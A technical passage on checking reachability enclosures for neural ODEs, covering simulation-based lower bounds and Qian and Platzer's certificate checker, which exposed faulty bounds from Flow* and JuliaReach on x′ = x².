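Simulated trajectories give an upper limit on how much too wide an enclosure is. Apart from small solver errors, every simulated state is reachable, so the tightest box around the simulated states is no wider than the tightest box around the true set. In the two-neuron example, simulations from the corners reach 0.1415, so Lohner's bound of 0.154 is at most 9% too wide.

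The same simulations can expose a faulty tool. If a simulated state lies outside the enclosure by more than the solver's error, the enclosure is wrong.

Sampling random starting states gives a poor lower bound on the reachable range in high dimensions. Suppose a coordinate at time t is the sum of 12 starting coordinates, each divided by √12. If the starting box has half-width r, the coordinate's maximum is 3.46r, reached from one corner of the box. Among 1,000 random starting states, the largest value is typically about 1.8r. Compared with these samples, even a perfect enclosure would look almost twice as wide as necessary in this coordinate.

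We can use the deformation gradient F to choose better starting states. For a linear flow, coordinate i is largest when the simulation starts at the corner whose signs match those in row i of F, and smallest when it starts at the opposite corner. Two simulations per coordinate, or 24 in 12 dimensions, therefore give the exact box. For a nonlinear network, these simulations may miss the extremes, but every simulated state still counts towards the lower bound.

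A failed search for a counterexample needs the same caution. Zeqiri and colleagues report that neural ODEs seemed unusually robust to adversarial attacks until stronger attacks succeeded. The early attacks may have failed because adaptive solvers hid the gradients that the attacks follow.

### Checking the proof instead of the tool

Simulations cannot prove that an enclosure is sound, and a validated solver is a long program in which mistakes are easy to make. Qian and Platzer propose that the solver output a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. Their paper covers tools based on Taylor models.

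For each time step, the certificate gives the starting set, a polynomial and a remainder interval. The checker verifies that the Picard operator maps the enclosure formed by the polynomial and remainder into itself with some margin, and that the end set of each step lies inside the starting set of the next. The check does not depend on how the solver found the polynomial.

Their example applies the test to x′ = x², with starting values z between 1 and 1.25 and a step of 1/8. The candidate is the polynomial z + z²t with a remainder of ±0.125. Applying the Picard operator once gives a new remainder between −0.047 and 0.082. This fits inside ±0.125, so the enclosure passes.

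A checker can reject a correct enclosure, so a rejection means only that the certificate doesn't prove the bound. Here, the exact solution differs from z + z²t by at most 0.0362, so a remainder of ±0.04 would be sound. But the Picard operator maps some paths in that enclosure to paths that rise as much as 0.0458 above the polynomial, so the checker would reject it.

Qian and Platzer extracted 17 certificates from three tools on benchmarks from an annual competition. The problems had between two and seven variables.

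| Tool | Certificates | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Flow* | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| JuliaReach | 5 | 0 | 5 |

All but one of the rejected certificates failed the test at the first step. Qian and Platzer found implementation faults through these failures and used them to construct enclosures that are definitely wrong. Both of their examples use x′ = x², whose exact solution is x₀/(1 − x₀t).

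For starting values between 7/8 and 9/8 and a single step of 1/1024, Flow* gave an upper bound of 1.12623719. Just before the end of the step, the trajectory from 9/8 is at 1.12623732, which exceeds that bound. When Qian and Platzer set a safety limit between these two numbers, Flow* wrongly reported that the system was safe.

The solver behind JuliaReach made a larger error. Starting from x = 1, it computed bounds of 1.14285534 and 1.14285536 for the state at time 1/8. The true value is 8/7, or about 1.14285714, which lies above the interval by about 76 times its width. In a comparison of widths, this interval would have looked excellent because it is so narrow.

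Errors this small can't be seen in a plot, and neither could the gap left by the faulty shrink-wrapping theorem. A simulation with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ won't detect them either. Test problems with known solutions can reveal them if the user compares enough digits.

The two faulty enclosures come from particular versions and settings, so they don't show that the volumes published in 2020 or the plots from 2022 were wrong. It is unclear whether TMJets21a, the JuliaReach algorithm in the NNVODE comparison, has the same fault. Until somebody checks, its smaller sets are weak evidence that it is the better tool.

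The checker also has to handle rounding correctly. The faster of its two versions, written in the proof language Lean 4, uses floating-point arithmetic with formally verified error bounds, though a user still has to trust Lean's compiler. The other version runs inside the theorem prover KeYmaera X and relies on a smaller trusted core, but it took about eight minutes to check ten of a problem's 10,001 steps. The Lean version checked all 10,001 in 103 seconds. Its longest successful check, of a 767-megabyte certificate, took about half an hour.

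The method accepts only polynomial equations, which excludes tanh networks as they stand. For a network with one hidden layer, x′ = W₂·tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, there is a way round this. Let z = tanh(W₁x + b₁) be the outputs of the hidden neurons. Since the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²,

zᵢ′ = (1 − zᵢ²)·(W₁(W₂z + b₂))ᵢ

The right-hand side is a polynomial in z. For the two-neuron network, with z₁ = tanh(x₁) and z₂ = tanh(x₂), this becomes

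z₁′ = −(1 − z₁²)z₂
z₂′ = (1 − z₂²)z₁

The starting box has half-width tanh(0.1) ≈ 0.0997, and the requirement x₁ < 0.15 becomes z₁ < 0.1488, rounded down to be safe. A Taylor model tool could produce a certificate for this system. The rewriting is less convenient with more neurons, because the new state has one coordinate per hidden neuron. A two-dimensional neural ODE with ten hidden neurons becomes a ten-dimensional system that starts from a curved two-dimensional surface, and a box around that surface would include many states the network cannot produce.
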